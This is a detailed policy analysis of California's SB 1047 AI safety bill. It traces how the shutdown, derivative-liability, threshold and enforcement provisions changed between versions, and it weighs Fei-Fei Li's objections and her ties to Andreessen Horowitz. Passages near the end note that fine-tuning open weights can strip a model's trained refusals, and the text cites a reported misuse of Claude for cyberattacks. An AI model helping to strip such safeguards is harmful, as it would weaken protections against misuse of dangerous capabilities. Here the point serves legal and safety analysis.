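Until June, the bill defined a full shutdown as stopping a covered model, and all its copies and derivatives, on computers in the "custody, control, or possession" of a person, without saying which person. A company that had published its weights could have read this as a duty to shut down other people's copies, which no company can do. By early April, the California Chamber of Commerce was objecting that developers would have to build shutdown capabilities into their models and might be liable for uses they did not control (CalChamber, 2024).

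The 5 June version, the California Legislature's *California Senate Bill SB1047* (2024), was much narrower. It covered only computers held by the model's original developer or by the operator of a computing cluster, including machines that either of them used remotely by agreement. Its exemption for standard licences put a student who downloaded an open-weight model on its published terms outside the definition, even if the student ran the model on a rented machine.

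Two weeks later the Assembly's privacy committee rewrote the definition, and Wiener accepted the amendments at its hearing, as a CalMatters transcript shows. The new wording was shorter and had no licence exception. It was still in the California Legislature's 3 July print, the current version of the bill when Li wrote. A full shutdown now meant the end of "any of the following": the training of a covered model, the operation of "a covered model", or the operation of "all covered model derivatives controlled by a developer". The definition therefore covered only those derivatives a developer controlled, but put no such limit on "a covered model".

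The enrolled bill, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), added the missing words, making the second item "a covered model controlled by a developer". The California Legislature's *California Senate Bill SB1047 Compare Versions* (2024) shows that this wording already appeared in the 22 August print, 16 days after Li's article.

| Version | Did the shutdown duty reach the model itself? | Did it reach copies and derivatives? |
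|---|---|---|
| 5 June | Only on machines held by the original developer or a cluster operator, and not under a standard licence | Same limits |
| June rewrite and 3 July | Yes, with no stated limit | Only if "controlled by a developer" |
| Enrolled | Only if "controlled by a developer" | Only if "controlled by a developer" |

The enrolled text also changed "any of the following" to "all of the following". Under the July wording, a developer that could halt only its own training run might have claimed this was a full shutdown. The final version was clearer about whose models counted, but also stricter about how much a developer had to be able to stop.

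### How wrong Li was on 6 August

On the most natural reading, the shutdown rule in the July text did not cover downloaded models. It applied to derivatives only if a developer controlled them, and almost anything a person might do with downloaded weights produced a derivative, since even an unmodified copy of a covered model counted as one. Someone who fine-tuned a model heavily enough to become a developer would have needed a way to shut down the result, but that person would have controlled the shutdown.

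The opposite reading relies on the words "a covered model" alone. A copy has the same weights as the original, and the same training run produced both, so a copy arguably counts as a covered model as well as a derivative. If it did, a developer would have had to be able to stop copies it did not hold. But this reading makes the phrase "controlled by a developer" almost meaningless. Courts generally avoid interpretations that make part of a statute pointless, and California courts also consult committee analyses when a text is ambiguous.

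The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection had already addressed the fear. *SB 1047* (2024), its staff analysis for the 18 June hearing, said that developers needed shutdown capabilities only for models "they themselves control". Staff wrote that the open-source community could "rest easy" because "the models they download will not contain an immutable kill switch". Li raised the same fear seven weeks later without mentioning the assurance or explaining why she doubted it.

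Li was therefore wrong on the main point, and Marcus was right to dispute her account of the rule. She was a little less clearly wrong on 6 August than she would have been on 22 August, because the July text left some room for doubt. A careful lawyer for an open-source project could reasonably have asked Wiener to add the four words that the legislature later added.

Even the broad reading would not have led to the outcome Li described, in which people lose models they have already built on. A company cannot recall published weights, and if it shipped them with software containing a switch, users could run the weights with different software. A law that required developers to keep power over every copy would have stopped them from publishing weights, so people would have had fewer new models to download.

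Li's worry about deletion had some basis in the bill. According to the committee's analysis, the attorney general could ask a court to order a full shutdown, or the deletion of a covered model and its weights, after a violation that had caused harm or posed an imminent threat to public safety. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, one of the bill's sponsors, noted in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* that the bill no longer named either remedy after the August changes, which suggests that it still did when Li was writing. But the June provision allowed orders against the person responsible for the violation, who would normally have been the company that trained the model, not a student who had downloaded it.

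Customers of closed models were the most exposed to a shutdown. When a startup fine-tunes a model through a company's online service, the company usually keeps the weights. The startup's version would therefore have been a derivative under the company's control, and a full shutdown would have taken down the startup's product too. The enrolled bill required developers to consider whether a shutdown might disrupt critical infrastructure, but it did not similarly protect ordinary customers. Companies can already withdraw their models, so the rule would have added only a little to the risk these customers face. Still, anyone who feared the kill switch had a reason to prefer downloaded models to hosted ones, which is nearly the reverse of Li's argument.

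### Rented computing clusters

In addition to its shutdown rule for developers, the bill required operators of large computing clusters to be able to shut down machines that certain customers were using. It defined a cluster as a set of networked machines with a theoretical capacity of at least 10^20 operations per second. Running at full capacity, a cluster of the minimum size would take about 12 days to perform the 10^26 operations in the bill's main test.

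The committee's staff said the duty covered resources a customer was using to train a covered model. The enrolled wording was broader and covered "any resources being used to train or operate models under the customer's control". On its face, this included a customer who was only running a downloaded open-weight model. The bill no longer contained the licence exception that might have protected that customer in early June.

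However, the duty applied only when a customer used enough computing power to train a covered model, far more than a student would use by renting a few graphics processors for a weekend. Cloud companies can already cut off customers for not paying or for breaching their terms. Switching off a rented machine also does not erase copies of the weights that the customer keeps elsewhere. The provision slightly qualifies the committee's assurance, because cloud companies would have had to be able to shut down the computers rented by the very largest users of open models, but it would have made little difference to the coders and academics Li was defending.

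### The original developer's responsibility for derivatives

Li could have made a stronger argument by focusing on developers' duties for models that other people had modified, rather than on the kill switch. Some duties, such as reporting safety incidents and certifying compliance each year, applied only to derivatives the developer controlled. But the duties to test for critical harm, put safeguards in place and withhold a model that posed an unreasonable risk also covered versions that other people might make after release, on computers the developer could not access. The bill defined modification broadly, to include giving a model new tools or data, combining it with other software, and "removing safeguards against hazardous misuse".

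Responsibility for a fine-tuned model passed to the person who fine-tuned it only if they used at least 3 × 10^25 operations. That is nearly a third of the computing power used to train a model just above the main threshold. Below that level, the original developer remained responsible for what the modified model might do. The committee's staff, who supported the bill, wrote of this arrangement that "it is not clear that this is possible."

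Their reason was that fine-tuning can change a model with very little data. GPT-4 was originally trained on 13 trillion tokens (words or fragments of words), according to leaked specifications that staff thought were roughly right but not entirely reliable. OpenAI had said its models began to behave differently after fine-tuning on 50 to 100 examples, which staff estimated at about 200,000 tokens. By these figures, the original training used 65 million times as much text as it took to start changing the model's behaviour.

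The gap between 200,000 tokens and the bill's threshold was nearly as large. The computing power needed to train the same model further rises roughly in proportion to the number of tokens. If a model had reached 10^26 operations by training on 13 trillion tokens, another 3 × 10^25 operations would cover about 4 trillion more. A stranger could therefore fine-tune the model on about 20 million times as much text as it took to start changing GPT-4's behaviour, and the original developer would still be responsible for the result.

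The comparison has a weakness, because a change in behaviour can be as harmless as a new tone or a preference for short answers, and training on 200,000 tokens of text will not give a model expert knowledge of viruses if it had none before. The danger is greater when a model already has harmful knowledge and its developer has trained it to refuse to share it, since removing a refusal usually takes much less work than teaching a new subject. The staff's figures therefore suggest that a developer who publishes a model with dangerous abilities cannot count on its refusals to contain them, though they do not show that anyone can make any model dangerous for a trivial sum.

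The bill treated open and closed models alike, but its duties would have been easier to meet for a company that kept its model weights private. Such a company can watch for suspicious requests, refuse certain kinds of fine-tuning and correct a safeguard that fails, while a company that publishes its weights has to get everything right before release. A company like Meta could have avoided this extra risk by keeping its weights private, but researchers and startups would then have lost access to them, as Li feared.

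Some opponents described the duty as broader than it was. Context Fund's *Analysis of the 7/3 Revision of SB 1047* predicted that large open models would be hard to develop or use in California because the bill required developers to prevent downstream modifications. The bill covered only unsafe modifications and derivatives that might cause a critical harm, so a hospital could have adapted a covered model to read scans without creating a problem for the company that published it. But a publisher cannot choose who modifies its open model, so it would still have had to consider dangerous modifications.

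The first covered models might also have been safe enough to publish. Staff thought it "possible, but unlikely" that GPT-4 could cause a critical harm, and that some models above the threshold might prove completely harmless. A company whose tests supported that conclusion could have released its model's weights under the bill. The pressure to withhold weights would have grown as models became more capable, and been greatest for the best open models.

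### What the August amendments changed

The committee's remedy, adjustable computing thresholds, would have created a dilemma for the state office that set them. Lowering the fine-tuning threshold would have relieved companies like Meta of responsibility for more of what others did with their models. But it would also have classified more of the small firms that build on those models as developers, requiring them to write safety protocols and hire auditors. Raising the threshold would have had the opposite effects.

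In August the legislature amended the bill to protect small firms. A fine-tuned model would become a new covered model only if the fine-tuning used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. State officials could change the computing threshold but not the dollar figure. Calvin presented this as a permanent guarantee that smaller fine-tuning projects would "never produce obligations under the bill". He added that people would not have to count earlier fine-tuning by others, which matters because an open model's history is often unclear.

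At first the $10 million minimum would have made little practical difference. If 10^26 operations cost about $100 million, as the pairing of those figures in the main test suggests, then 3 × 10^25 operations would cost about $30 million, well above the minimum. The minimum would have become important only if computing power became much cheaper or the state lowered the computing threshold. In either case, it would have protected only people who adapt models. The developer who published the original model would have stayed responsible for modified versions, and the state would have lost some of its power to shift that responsibility to someone else.

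This amendment was also carelessly drafted. In the enrolled bill's definition of a derivative, the clause on fine-tuned copies mentioned only those whose fine-tuning cost more than $10 million. Under a literal reading, a copy fine-tuned for $1,000 was neither a new covered model nor a derivative under that clause. This could have removed the original developer's duties for the cheap modifications that worried the committee. The gap was probably a mistake, since *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary*, a guide to the amended bill, described a derivative simply as a copy or modified version of a covered model. The bill also required courts to interpret it liberally in line with its purposes, and still required developers to test for the risks of later modification, so a publisher would have been unwise to rely on the gap.

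A second amendment helped publishers more. The July text covered harms that a model "caused or enabled". The final text changed this to "caused or materially enabled" and excluded harms to which the developer's own creation, storage, use or release of the model had not materially contributed. In Calvin's example, a bad actor makes a safe model dangerous but could just as easily have built a dangerous one from scratch. The original developer would not be responsible, because its model had made no real difference. According to the *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary*, judges would often ask whether the attacker could have caused the harm without the model.

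The legislature also changed the ban on release. In July, the ban applied if there was an unreasonable risk that a model or derivative "can" cause or enable a critical harm. The enrolled bill replaced "can" with "will". Almost any powerful tool can cause harm in some imaginable circumstances, so the new wording required developers to judge how likely such harm was, not just whether it was possible. Together with the change from "reasonable assurance" to reasonable care, this made it easier to defend publishing a model after serious testing.

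The "materially enabled" limit gave the least protection to publishers of open models near the frontier, which were also the models that gave universities access to something close to the best technology. A company that released an open model no better than several already available could argue that an attacker would have used one of those instead. That argument was harder to make for the most capable open model in the world, because an attacker might have chosen it for what it alone could do.

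### Whether open releases should face a hurdle

Li and Bengio would have drawn opposite conclusions from the staff's doubt. If no developer can vouch for what other people will do with published weights, an opponent can argue that the bill requires the impossible. Bengio accepted that some models should stay unpublished, and on that view a company that cannot show its model is safe for others to use has a good reason to withhold it.

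Bengio has the better argument where the danger is great and the evidence for it is strong. A company would not normally be excused from a safety rule because its product was too hard to control. But his argument depends on tests that can tell dangerous models from harmless ones. If the tests are unreliable, a cautious company will withhold harmless models too, and the public will lose the benefits of those models without becoming any safer.

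A developer can test for misuse without predicting the behaviour of every user. It can fine-tune its own model for a harmful purpose and measure how much the result would help an attacker. The 5 June version of the bill described this kind of test, and counted a dangerous capability even if it appeared only after "third-party experts" had modified the model to demonstrate it. Later versions dropped that wording but still required developers to explain how their tests dealt with modifications. If the model remained of little use to an attacker even after experts had tried to make it dangerous, the company would have had a sound basis for publishing it. The method has limits, since no company would spend tens of millions of dollars testing each possible misuse, and a later attacker might know a better technique.

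Research since the veto has given developers more reason to test models in this way and less reason to rely on refusals. In 2025 and 2026, researchers continued to find that people who had a model's weights could remove its trained refusals with modest fine-tuning. Some other safeguards lasted longer, such as leaving dangerous material out of the original training data, which limits what a model can reveal once it stops refusing. But an attacker can train the model on the missing material or supply it in a prompt, and a capable model may be able to reason from it. The committee's doubt therefore still looks justified for models with dangerous abilities, and a law like SB 1047 would probably have kept some of the most capable open-weight models from being published. Whether that would have been harmful or beneficial depends on how dangerous those models were, which Li did not discuss in her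 article.

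## Who would have been liable, and whether universities and small companies were covered

Li's first argument against the bill was that it would hold a model's original developer liable for misuse, along with the person who misused it. As a general description, this is wrong about both parties. The bill imposed duties on developers of covered models and operators of large computing clusters, and let the state sue them for breaking those duties. It created no new liability for people who misuse models, and a developer that had met its duties was not liable under the bill even if someone else later misused the model.

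### Who could sue, and for what

Under the 3 July version of the bill, the attorney general could sue over any violation, and the state's Labor Commissioner could enforce some of the whistleblower protections. Neither that version nor the one the Legislature passed gave victims of a misused model a right to sue under the bill. They could still have sued under tort law, the general law of civil wrongs such as negligence, which both versions left in place. Ramakrishnan argues in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* that tort law will largely govern frontier AI until legislators regulate the development and release of models more heavily.

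SB 1047 might have indirectly helped victims sue developers that violated it. California courts presume negligence when someone breaks a safety law and so causes the kind of injury the law aims to prevent. That presumption could have applied only to companies that had duties under the bill.

Under the July text, a developer that broke the rules from 2026 onwards faced a civil penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, and up to 30% for later violations. The attorney general could also recover damages, punitive damages and legal fees. A court could order a developer to shut down or delete a model only if there was actual harm or an imminent threat.

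The July penalties had no such condition. A company that filed its yearly certification late could in principle have owed more than $10 million, even if its model had harmed nobody. This supports Li's claim that the bill would "unduly punish developers" better than her example of misuse does. A court would probably have imposed far less for a late form, but the text set only a maximum penalty.

In August the legislature removed that risk and rewrote much of the enforcement scheme. The main differences between the July print and the California Legislature's enrolled bill were these:

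| | 3 July print | Enrolled bill |
|---|---|---|
| Who could sue | Attorney general, and the Labor Commissioner over some whistleblower violations | Attorney general |
| Main standard for developers | Reasonable assurance | Reasonable care |
| Penalty of up to 10% or 30% of computing cost | For any violation | Only if the violation caused death, injury, property damage or theft, or posed an imminent threat to public safety |
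| Yearly compliance document | Certification under penalty of perjury | Statement, with no perjury clause |
| Safety protocol | Copy to a new state office | Redacted copy published, full copy to the attorney general on request |
| Outside audits begin | 2028 | 2026 |

The law firm briefing *California's SB 1047 Would Impose New Safety Requirements for Developers* (Morgan Lewis, 2024) summarised the change as allowing civil penalties only after actual harm or an imminent threat. That is right for the large penalties on developers, but cluster operators, and auditors in some circumstances, could still have owed $50,000 for a first violation without any harm. The attorney general could also have asked a court to stop a violation before anyone was hurt.

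The bill allowed penalties for harms less serious than a critical harm. If a developer neglected the required security measures and a thief stole the model's weights, the theft alone might have been enough for a penalty, even if the thief never used them in an attack. Supporters who described the bill as being only about catastrophes were right about its purpose and most of its duties, but not about every harm that could lead to a penalty.

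Some of the August changes made the bill stricter. Outside audits would have started two years earlier. Under the July version, a harm did not count as critical if it came from information publicly accessible elsewhere. The final text kept that exception only for information an "ordinary person" could reasonably have found. Calvin, the sponsor's lawyer, gave the example of a model that combines obscure virology papers into instructions for a weapon. The developer could no longer have used the excuse that a specialist might have found those papers.

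### From reasonable assurance to reasonable care

Under the July text, a developer's safety protocol had to give "reasonable assurance" against critical harm, which the bill defined only as not meaning full or practical certainty. Financial auditors use the same phrase for a high level of confidence, so a cautious lawyer might have read it as setting a high standard for the result. A developer could have run every known test, found the results inconclusive, and still lacked the required assurance.

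Reasonable care is a test of conduct. It asks whether the developer behaved as a reasonable person would have in its position, and courts have long experience of applying it to doctors, drivers and manufacturers. As the Carnegie Endowment reported, supporters noted that the new standard echoed existing law. The enrolled bill also listed four considerations for judges:

- the quality of the developer's safety protocol;
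- how faithfully the developer followed it;
- how it compared with those of developers of similarly powerful models;
- how rigorously the developer had investigated and managed the risk of critical harm.

None of these factors was conclusive. The comparison with other developers gave companies some protection when the science was uncertain, since a company that matched its rivals' best practice would have been hard to call careless. It also meant that a court might have treated poor practices as reasonable if the whole industry shared them.

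Even after the change, the final bill's ban on releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm did not mention care. On a strict reading, a developer could have broken the ban by releasing a model with a danger that diligent testing had missed. But a court would probably have judged whether a risk was unreasonable partly by what the developer could have known, so in practice the ban might have been similar to a duty of care.

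Some critics thought the bill was too lenient for this reason. In *The Pros and Cons of California's Proposed SB-1047 AI Safety Law*, Weil (2024) noted that the May version would make developers liable only if they failed to take the precautions it listed. Weil, a law professor, wanted strict liability, under which a developer pays for the harm its model causes even if the developer was careful. He argued that nobody yet knew how to make frontier models safe, so it would often be impossible to prove that a developer should have done better. Companies that expected to pay for every disaster would have a reason to invent better precautions instead of copying their rivals'.

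Li's fear that developers would act defensively would apply much more strongly to Weil's proposal than to SB 1047. Weil answered this concern by arguing that a model should still be profitable if its value to society exceeds the harm it causes. This argument works fairly well for a company that sells access to its model, but less well for one that gives the weights away, because it would pay for the harm and collect little of the benefit. Strict liability could therefore have discouraged open releases even when they were good for the public. SB 1047 would have discouraged them less, because a careful publisher would have had a defence.

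### A fraud and an attack on a power grid

Suppose a startup with three employees spends $20,000 fine-tuning a small open-weight model to write emails for shops. A criminal then uses the service to impersonate a bank and steal $2 million from the bank's customers. A "budding" entrepreneur might well fail to predict this kind of misuse.

Under SB 1047, the attorney general would have had no case against the startup. Its model and the model it started from were both far too small to be covered, and the fraud fell far short of a critical harm. Even if the startup had fine-tuned a covered model, $20,000 of extra training would not have made it a developer under the bill. Prosecutors could still have charged the criminal under existing fraud law, and the bank's customers could still have tried to sue the startup for negligence, as they could have without the bill.

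Suppose a large company spends $150 million on computing power to train a covered model. After its release, attackers use it to get precise instructions for disabling a regional power grid, and the attack does $800 million of damage. The damage would have counted as a critical harm, unless the attackers could easily have found the same instructions elsewhere. The company's liability would then have depended on what it did before the release.

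The company would have had a good defence under the enrolled bill if it had brought in outside experts, found that the model gave little useful help, and installed sensible safeguards that the attackers defeated with a new technique. Its defence would have been weaker under the July text, because the attorney general could have argued that the tests never gave reasonable assurance. If the company's own testers had obtained the instructions and its executives had released the model anyway, it would probably have lost under either version.

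The penalty for a first violation could then have reached $15 million, less than 2% of the damage. Weil had criticised this formula because the cost of training a model is a poor measure of how dangerous it is. Damages could have been much larger, though the bill did not specify how courts should calculate them or who should receive the money. Punitive damages would have required proof of malice, oppression or fraud.

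Li's claim is closest to the truth in this last case, where a developer is held liable for a crime that someone else committed. The California Chamber of Commerce had made a similar complaint, quoted in the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis. It said that liability should rest with the user who intended harm, rather than "automatically defaulting" to a developer who could not have foreseen it. But the bill did not make developers automatically liable. Negligence law already holds businesses responsible for some crimes by others, such as when a landlord ignores repeated warnings about a broken lock. A developer who knows that its model can help disable a power grid is in a similar position.

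### What it cost to reach the threshold

According to Li, the bill would cover a model that passed either a computing threshold or a $100 million cost threshold. For newly trained models, the bill required both. This matters for universities because the same amount of computing power costs less each year as chips improve. If the computing threshold had been enough on its own, universities might eventually have reached it on modest budgets. Because the bill also required a cost above $100 million, cheaper chips would not have made their models more likely to be covered.

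The cost of 10^26 operations in 2024 can be estimated from Nvidia's H100, the chip that most large developers were using. An H100 could in theory perform about 10^15 operations per second in the number format normally used for training, but large training runs achieved roughly 40% of that, or 4 × 10^14 per chip.

- Dividing 10^26 operations by 4 × 10^14 per second gives 2.5 × 10^11 chip-seconds.
- That is about 69 million chip-hours.
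- At $2 per chip-hour, the total is about $140 million.

The assumed price was reasonable for large customers at the time. When the Chinese company DeepSeek published the training cost of its V3 model in December 2024, it assumed a rental price of $2 an hour for a close variant of the H100. The biggest cloud companies listed much higher prices for short rentals, which would raise the estimate. The assumed speed is also realistic. Meta reported about 31 million chip-hours for the largest Llama 3.1 model, which took 3.8 × 10^25 operations. At Meta's slightly lower average speed, 10^26 operations would have cost about $160 million.

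Meta's figures also show how quickly the largest models were approaching the threshold. In June, staff of the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection said the most advanced models were at about a tenth of the threshold. Five weeks later, Meta released Llama 3.1, which was at more than a third.

By the same arithmetic, the dollar condition would have become the harder one to meet once the price fell below about $1.44 per chip-hour, because a developer could then have passed 10^26 operations at a cost below $100 million. The committee's staff wrote that the legislature might have to change the figure if such models became both cheaper and dangerous. The safeguard for universities and startups was thus also a weakness in the bill, since it could have exempted dangerous models that were cheap to train.

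Li called the threshold arbitrary, and in one sense it was, as speed limits are, because a model trained with slightly less computing power would have been about as dangerous. But President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI had used the same figure before Wiener did, as Morgan Lewis noted, while the European Union had chosen 10^25, a tenth as much. The threshold was an easy way to decide which developers should run tests, and the tests were meant to show which models were dangerous.

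### Small companies in 2024

Wiener told the Assembly's privacy committee that the bill was "not about smaller AI models", according to the CalMatters transcript. Most startups could not have afforded enough computing to reach the bill's threshold. Y Combinator, which campaigned against the bill, invested $500,000 in each company it accepted. A company that spent all of it renting chips at $2 an hour could have performed about 3.6 × 10^23 operations, less than half of 1% of the threshold.

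A few startups had enough money to train a covered model. Elon Musk's xAI raised $6 billion in May 2024, and the French company Mistral raised about €600 million in June. A firm that can spend more than $100 million on a single training run can also afford to test the resulting model, and few people would call it "little tech". Morgan Lewis concluded that the requirements were less likely to affect startups, "at least in the near term".

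According to the same briefing, the bill would also have applied to companies outside California that offered their models there. A developer could not have avoided it by moving its headquarters to Texas. That weakens the prediction by some of Li's fellow opponents that AI companies would leave the state because of the bill, although researchers might still have left for other reasons.

### Whether a richer university would have crossed the line

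Academic models were far below the threshold in 2024. Li had said in 2023 that she knew of no university with more than 1,000 graphics processors. A university running 1,000 H100s day and night would have needed almost eight years to perform 10^26 operations. In January 2024, the University of Texas at Austin announced a cluster of 600 H100s, which was large by academic standards but would have needed about 13 years.

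Li, though, expected greater public investment to bring universities under the bill in the future. The $100 million condition applied to each model, not to total academic AI spending, so a university would have had to spend more than that on a single training run. In January 2023, a federal task force proposed spending $2.6 billion over six years on the National AI Research Resource, the shared pool of computing power for which Li had campaigned. One $140 million run would have used about a third of a year's funding, which would have been hard to justify for a resource meant to serve thousands of researchers.

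Academic projects since then have stayed well below the threshold. In August 2025, the National Science Foundation and Nvidia committed $152 million over five years to a project led by the Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit in Seattle, to build open models for science with several universities. That budget would pay for roughly one training run at the bill's threshold. In September 2025, two Swiss universities and the national supercomputing centre released Apertus, an open model whose largest version took nearly 7 × 10^24 operations to train, about 7% of the threshold.

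Large companies have since trained models above the bill's computing threshold of 10^26 operations. Outside analysts estimate that xAI's Grok 3, released in February 2025, was well above it, and OpenAI's GPT-4.5, released the same month, probably passed it too. Developers rarely publish these figures, so any list of such models is partly guesswork, but no university is known to have trained one.

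If a university had trained a model covered by the bill, its obligations might have depended on whether it was public or private. A developer had to be a "person", which the bill defined to include individuals, companies, associations and "any other nongovernmental organization". Stanford, Li's university, is a private corporation and would have counted. The University of California probably would not have, because it is part of the state. Stanford could therefore have had to write a safety protocol and hire an auditor for a model that Berkeley could have trained without doing either. A joint project between the two would have been harder to classify. No court ever interpreted the definition.

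The exemption is hard to justify on safety grounds, because an attacker can do as much harm with a model from a public university as with one from a company. But it further limits the cases to which Li's prediction could apply, since much of the public investment she wanted would presumably have gone to public institutions.

The August amendments made the bill stricter in one respect for a private university that did cross the threshold. The July text required a safety assessment before the developer used the model, but banned unreasonably risky models only from commercial or public use. The enrolled bill applied both the assessment requirement and the ban to any use beyond training, "reasonable evaluation" and legal compliance. A Stanford laboratory that had trained a covered model could have studied its dangers before completing the bill's checks, but would have had to complete them before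 using the model for, say, chemistry research.

SB 1047 could also have helped academics through CalCompute, a proposed computing cluster, if a later budget had funded it. Under the enrolled version, a 14-member consortium drawn partly from public and private research institutions would have planned the cluster and tried to place it within the University of California. After the veto, Wiener's next bill, the California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025), also set up a consortium to design CalCompute. Li was right that universities lacked computing power, but SB 1047 was more likely to ease that shortage than to regulate universities.

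### Companies that build on other people's models

The more serious risk to small companies was indirect. Most of them do not train large models but pay to use a large company's model or download an open one, so any change in what the large developers offered would have affected them. The AI Alliance, a group of companies and researchers that promotes open AI, made this argument in a statement quoted in Campus Technology's *California AI Regulation Bill Advances to Assembly Vote with Key Amendments* (2024). It accepted that the bill did not target open-source development but expected it to affect the open-source community "dramatically".

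The statement objected that the bill would cover models with "similar performance" to those above the computing threshold, but Wiener had removed that test by early June. The test could have covered small developers, because training methods improve and a cheap model can soon match an expensive one. Some of the fear about startups in August seems to have been based on this earlier version of the bill.

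Prices might have risen, but probably not by much. If testing and audits had cost a developer $5 million, for example, that would have added less than 4% to a $140 million training run, and the developer would have spread the cost over millions of users. Developers might also have imposed stricter rules on customers, such as limits on fine-tuning or more identity checks. These rules would have been more of a nuisance for a startup than for a large company with its own lawyers.

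Both versions of the bill would have voided any contract that shifted liability for a violation to someone else in exchange for access to the developer's products. A large company could not, for example, have made a startup agree to pay the company's penalties to the state.

The July text would also have protected small customers by requiring cluster operators and developers of covered models to publish uniform prices. It expressly let cluster operators offer universities free or discounted computing power, but had no such provision for developers who sold access to models, so a developer might have wondered whether an academic discount was legal. This was a real, if minor, problem for universities in the text that Li was criticising, and she did not mention it. Calvin reported that Wiener removed the pricing rules in August after complaints from startups and larger companies. The final bill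 also lacked a committee from the July version that would have advised the legislature on tax credits for developers of smaller open-source models.

Events in 2025 suggest that small companies and universities would still have had a good supply of open models under SB 1047. Training DeepSeek's V3 took about a thirtieth of 10^26 operations and cost less than $6 million in chip time by the company's own estimate, which left out earlier research and experiments. DeepSeek built its R1 reasoning model on V3, and in January 2025 R1 came close to the best American models in mathematics and programming. SB 1047 would have covered neither model, so startups and universities could still have downloaded both. This counts against Li's prediction that the bill would cripple academic research, at least for the bill's first year or two. It also counts against the bill's supporters' assumption that the most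 capable models would be the most expensive.

### Bias, deepfakes and catastrophes

Other opponents shared Li's complaint that the bill did not address bias and deepfakes. The Carnegie Endowment listed disinformation, discrimination and lost jobs among the nearer-term problems that opponents said the bill would leave unsolved. Supporters conceded that the bill did not cover these problems, and Wiener pointed to other bills.

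On deepfakes, the legislature largely did what he said. In September 2024, Newsom signed bills from the same session that made it a crime to create and distribute realistic sexual images of a real person without consent in ways that cause serious distress, extended the law on child sexual abuse material to AI-made images, and protected performers against unauthorised digital copies. Another bill required large AI companies to offer tools for detecting content made with their systems. Two more restricted deceptive election deepfakes, one by requiring large platforms to block or label them.

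A federal judge struck down both election laws in August 2025, one because it conflicted with federal protection for online platforms and the other because it violated freedom of speech. Adding the same rules to SB 1047 would not have prevented them from being struck down.

Wiener's answer on bias turned out to be weaker. The main bill on his list would have required companies to assess automated decision tools, such as software that ranks job applicants, for discrimination. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chaired the privacy committee that had approved SB 1047, wrote the bill, but it never reached a final vote. State regulators later filled part of the gap by applying employment discrimination law to automated hiring tools, under rules in force since October 2025. Li was right that California had not dealt with bias by the summer of 2024, but vetoing SB 1047 did not change that.

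Deepfakes have since done enough harm to justify her concern. In late December 2025 and January 2026, users of the social network X used xAI's chatbot Grok to produce huge numbers of sexualised images of real women, and some of children. California's attorney general opened an investigation. xAI is one of the few companies known to have trained models large enough for SB 1047, so the bill would probably have covered Grok but done nothing about these images. The state had to rely on other laws, as Wiener had said it should.

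Evidence about the more extreme dangers has grown too. In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards because it could not rule out that the model would help people with basic technical training make biological or chemical weapons. That November, it reported that a group it believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude to do most of the work in attacks on about 30 organisations, a few of which succeeded. Neither case met SB 1047's definition of a critical harm. But an attack carried out largely by a model is much closer to what the bill was written to address than anything Li's readers could have cited in August 2024, and a law against deepfakes would not have covered it.

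## World Labs and the conflict-of-interest criticism

When Li's article appeared, she was running an AI company called World Labs. One of its main investors was Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), the venture capital firm leading the campaign against SB 1047. Li mentioned neither the company nor the investor in the article, and some of the bill's supporters accused her of failing to disclose a conflict of interest.

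The accusation combines several claims that need different evidence. Li may have owed her readers a disclosure even if World Labs had nothing to gain from a veto, and a benefit to the company would not prove that she opposed the bill because of it.

### What the press had reported by August

Li and three colleagues founded World Labs to build AI models that can generate and understand three-dimensional spaces. Sources disagree about the month. World Labs (2026) gives only the year, 2024, while Contrary Research gives January and the Financial Times said April. The April date is the basis for a claim, still repeated by Fortune (2025), that the company reached a $1 billion valuation in four months. Li had been planning the company for longer than that. Casado and Wang (2024), two investors at a16z, wrote in *What's In a World?* that she had approached the firm in 2023.

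Reuters named a16z as an early investor in the startup at the start of May 2024, and Fortune (2024) covered the company on 6 May. On 17 July the Financial Times reported that investors had valued it at more than $1 billion. SiliconANGLE's *AI pioneer Fei-Fei Li reportedly raises $100M for new spatial intelligence startup* (2024), a summary published the same day, reported that it had raised about $100 million over two rounds from investors including a16z and Radical Ventures, a Toronto fund where Li was a scientific partner. But the Financial Times text, as reproduced by OODA Loop, attributes the $100 million to the latest round alone. Li did not respond to the newspaper's requests for comment.

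Her article came out 20 days later. On 13 September, 16 days before the veto, World Labs announced that it had raised $230 million, more than twice the sum reported in July. According to Reuters' *'AI godmother' Fei-Fei Li raises $230 million to launch AI startup* (2024), a16z, New Enterprise Associates and Radical Ventures jointly led the funding, and the investment arms of the chipmakers AMD, Intel and Nvidia also took part. Investors may have committed the additional money while Li was publicly opposing the bill, or the newspaper's sources in July may have known about only part of the funding.

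### Andreessen Horowitz's campaign

a16z had far more at stake in the bill than World Labs did. It told Wiener that it managed investments in nearly 100 AI companies. These included xAI and Mistral, two of the few startups rich enough to train a model that SB 1047 would cover.

a16z was "perhaps the most prominent critic" of the bill, according to *AI Safety Newsletter #40*, published by the Center for AI Safety, which was linked to one of the bill's sponsors. In *Lies and deception*, the journalists Shakeel Hashim and Garrison Lovely reported that the firm had hired one of Newsom's closest advisers as a lobbyist, urged voters to lobby against the bill, and encouraged senior politicians to criticise it. Astral Codex Ten, a blog that supported the bill, called the campaign especially public and confrontational.

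In late June, a16z predicted in an open letter that the bill would "stifle open-source AI development" and discourage investment and small businesses, as Goldman reported. Wiener replied on 1 July. The firm answered him in a 14-page letter on 2 August, four days before Li's article.

In that letter, a16z said that even early-stage AI startups "routinely" had training costs above $100 million. Its evidence was that many startups, including several it had funded, had raised more than that to pay for training. But a company can raise several hundred million dollars without spending $100 million on any one model.

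The firm also counted three existing models trained with more than 3 × 10^25 operations, and predicted that the number of covered models would at least triple within a year. That threshold applied only to fine-tuning a model that was already covered, so none of the three was a covered model. a16z also wrongly told Wiener that anyone who modified a covered model "in any way" would be subject to the law.

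The letter's argument against the perjury clause was stronger. Executives would have had to swear to estimates of risks nobody could measure precisely. a16z predicted that lawyers would tell executives to list every danger they could imagine, which would make the certifications less informative. The legislature removed the clause later that month. The firm also pointed out that a startup could lose a model it relied on if the attorney general got the developer to shut it down, which was a more realistic worry than Li's.

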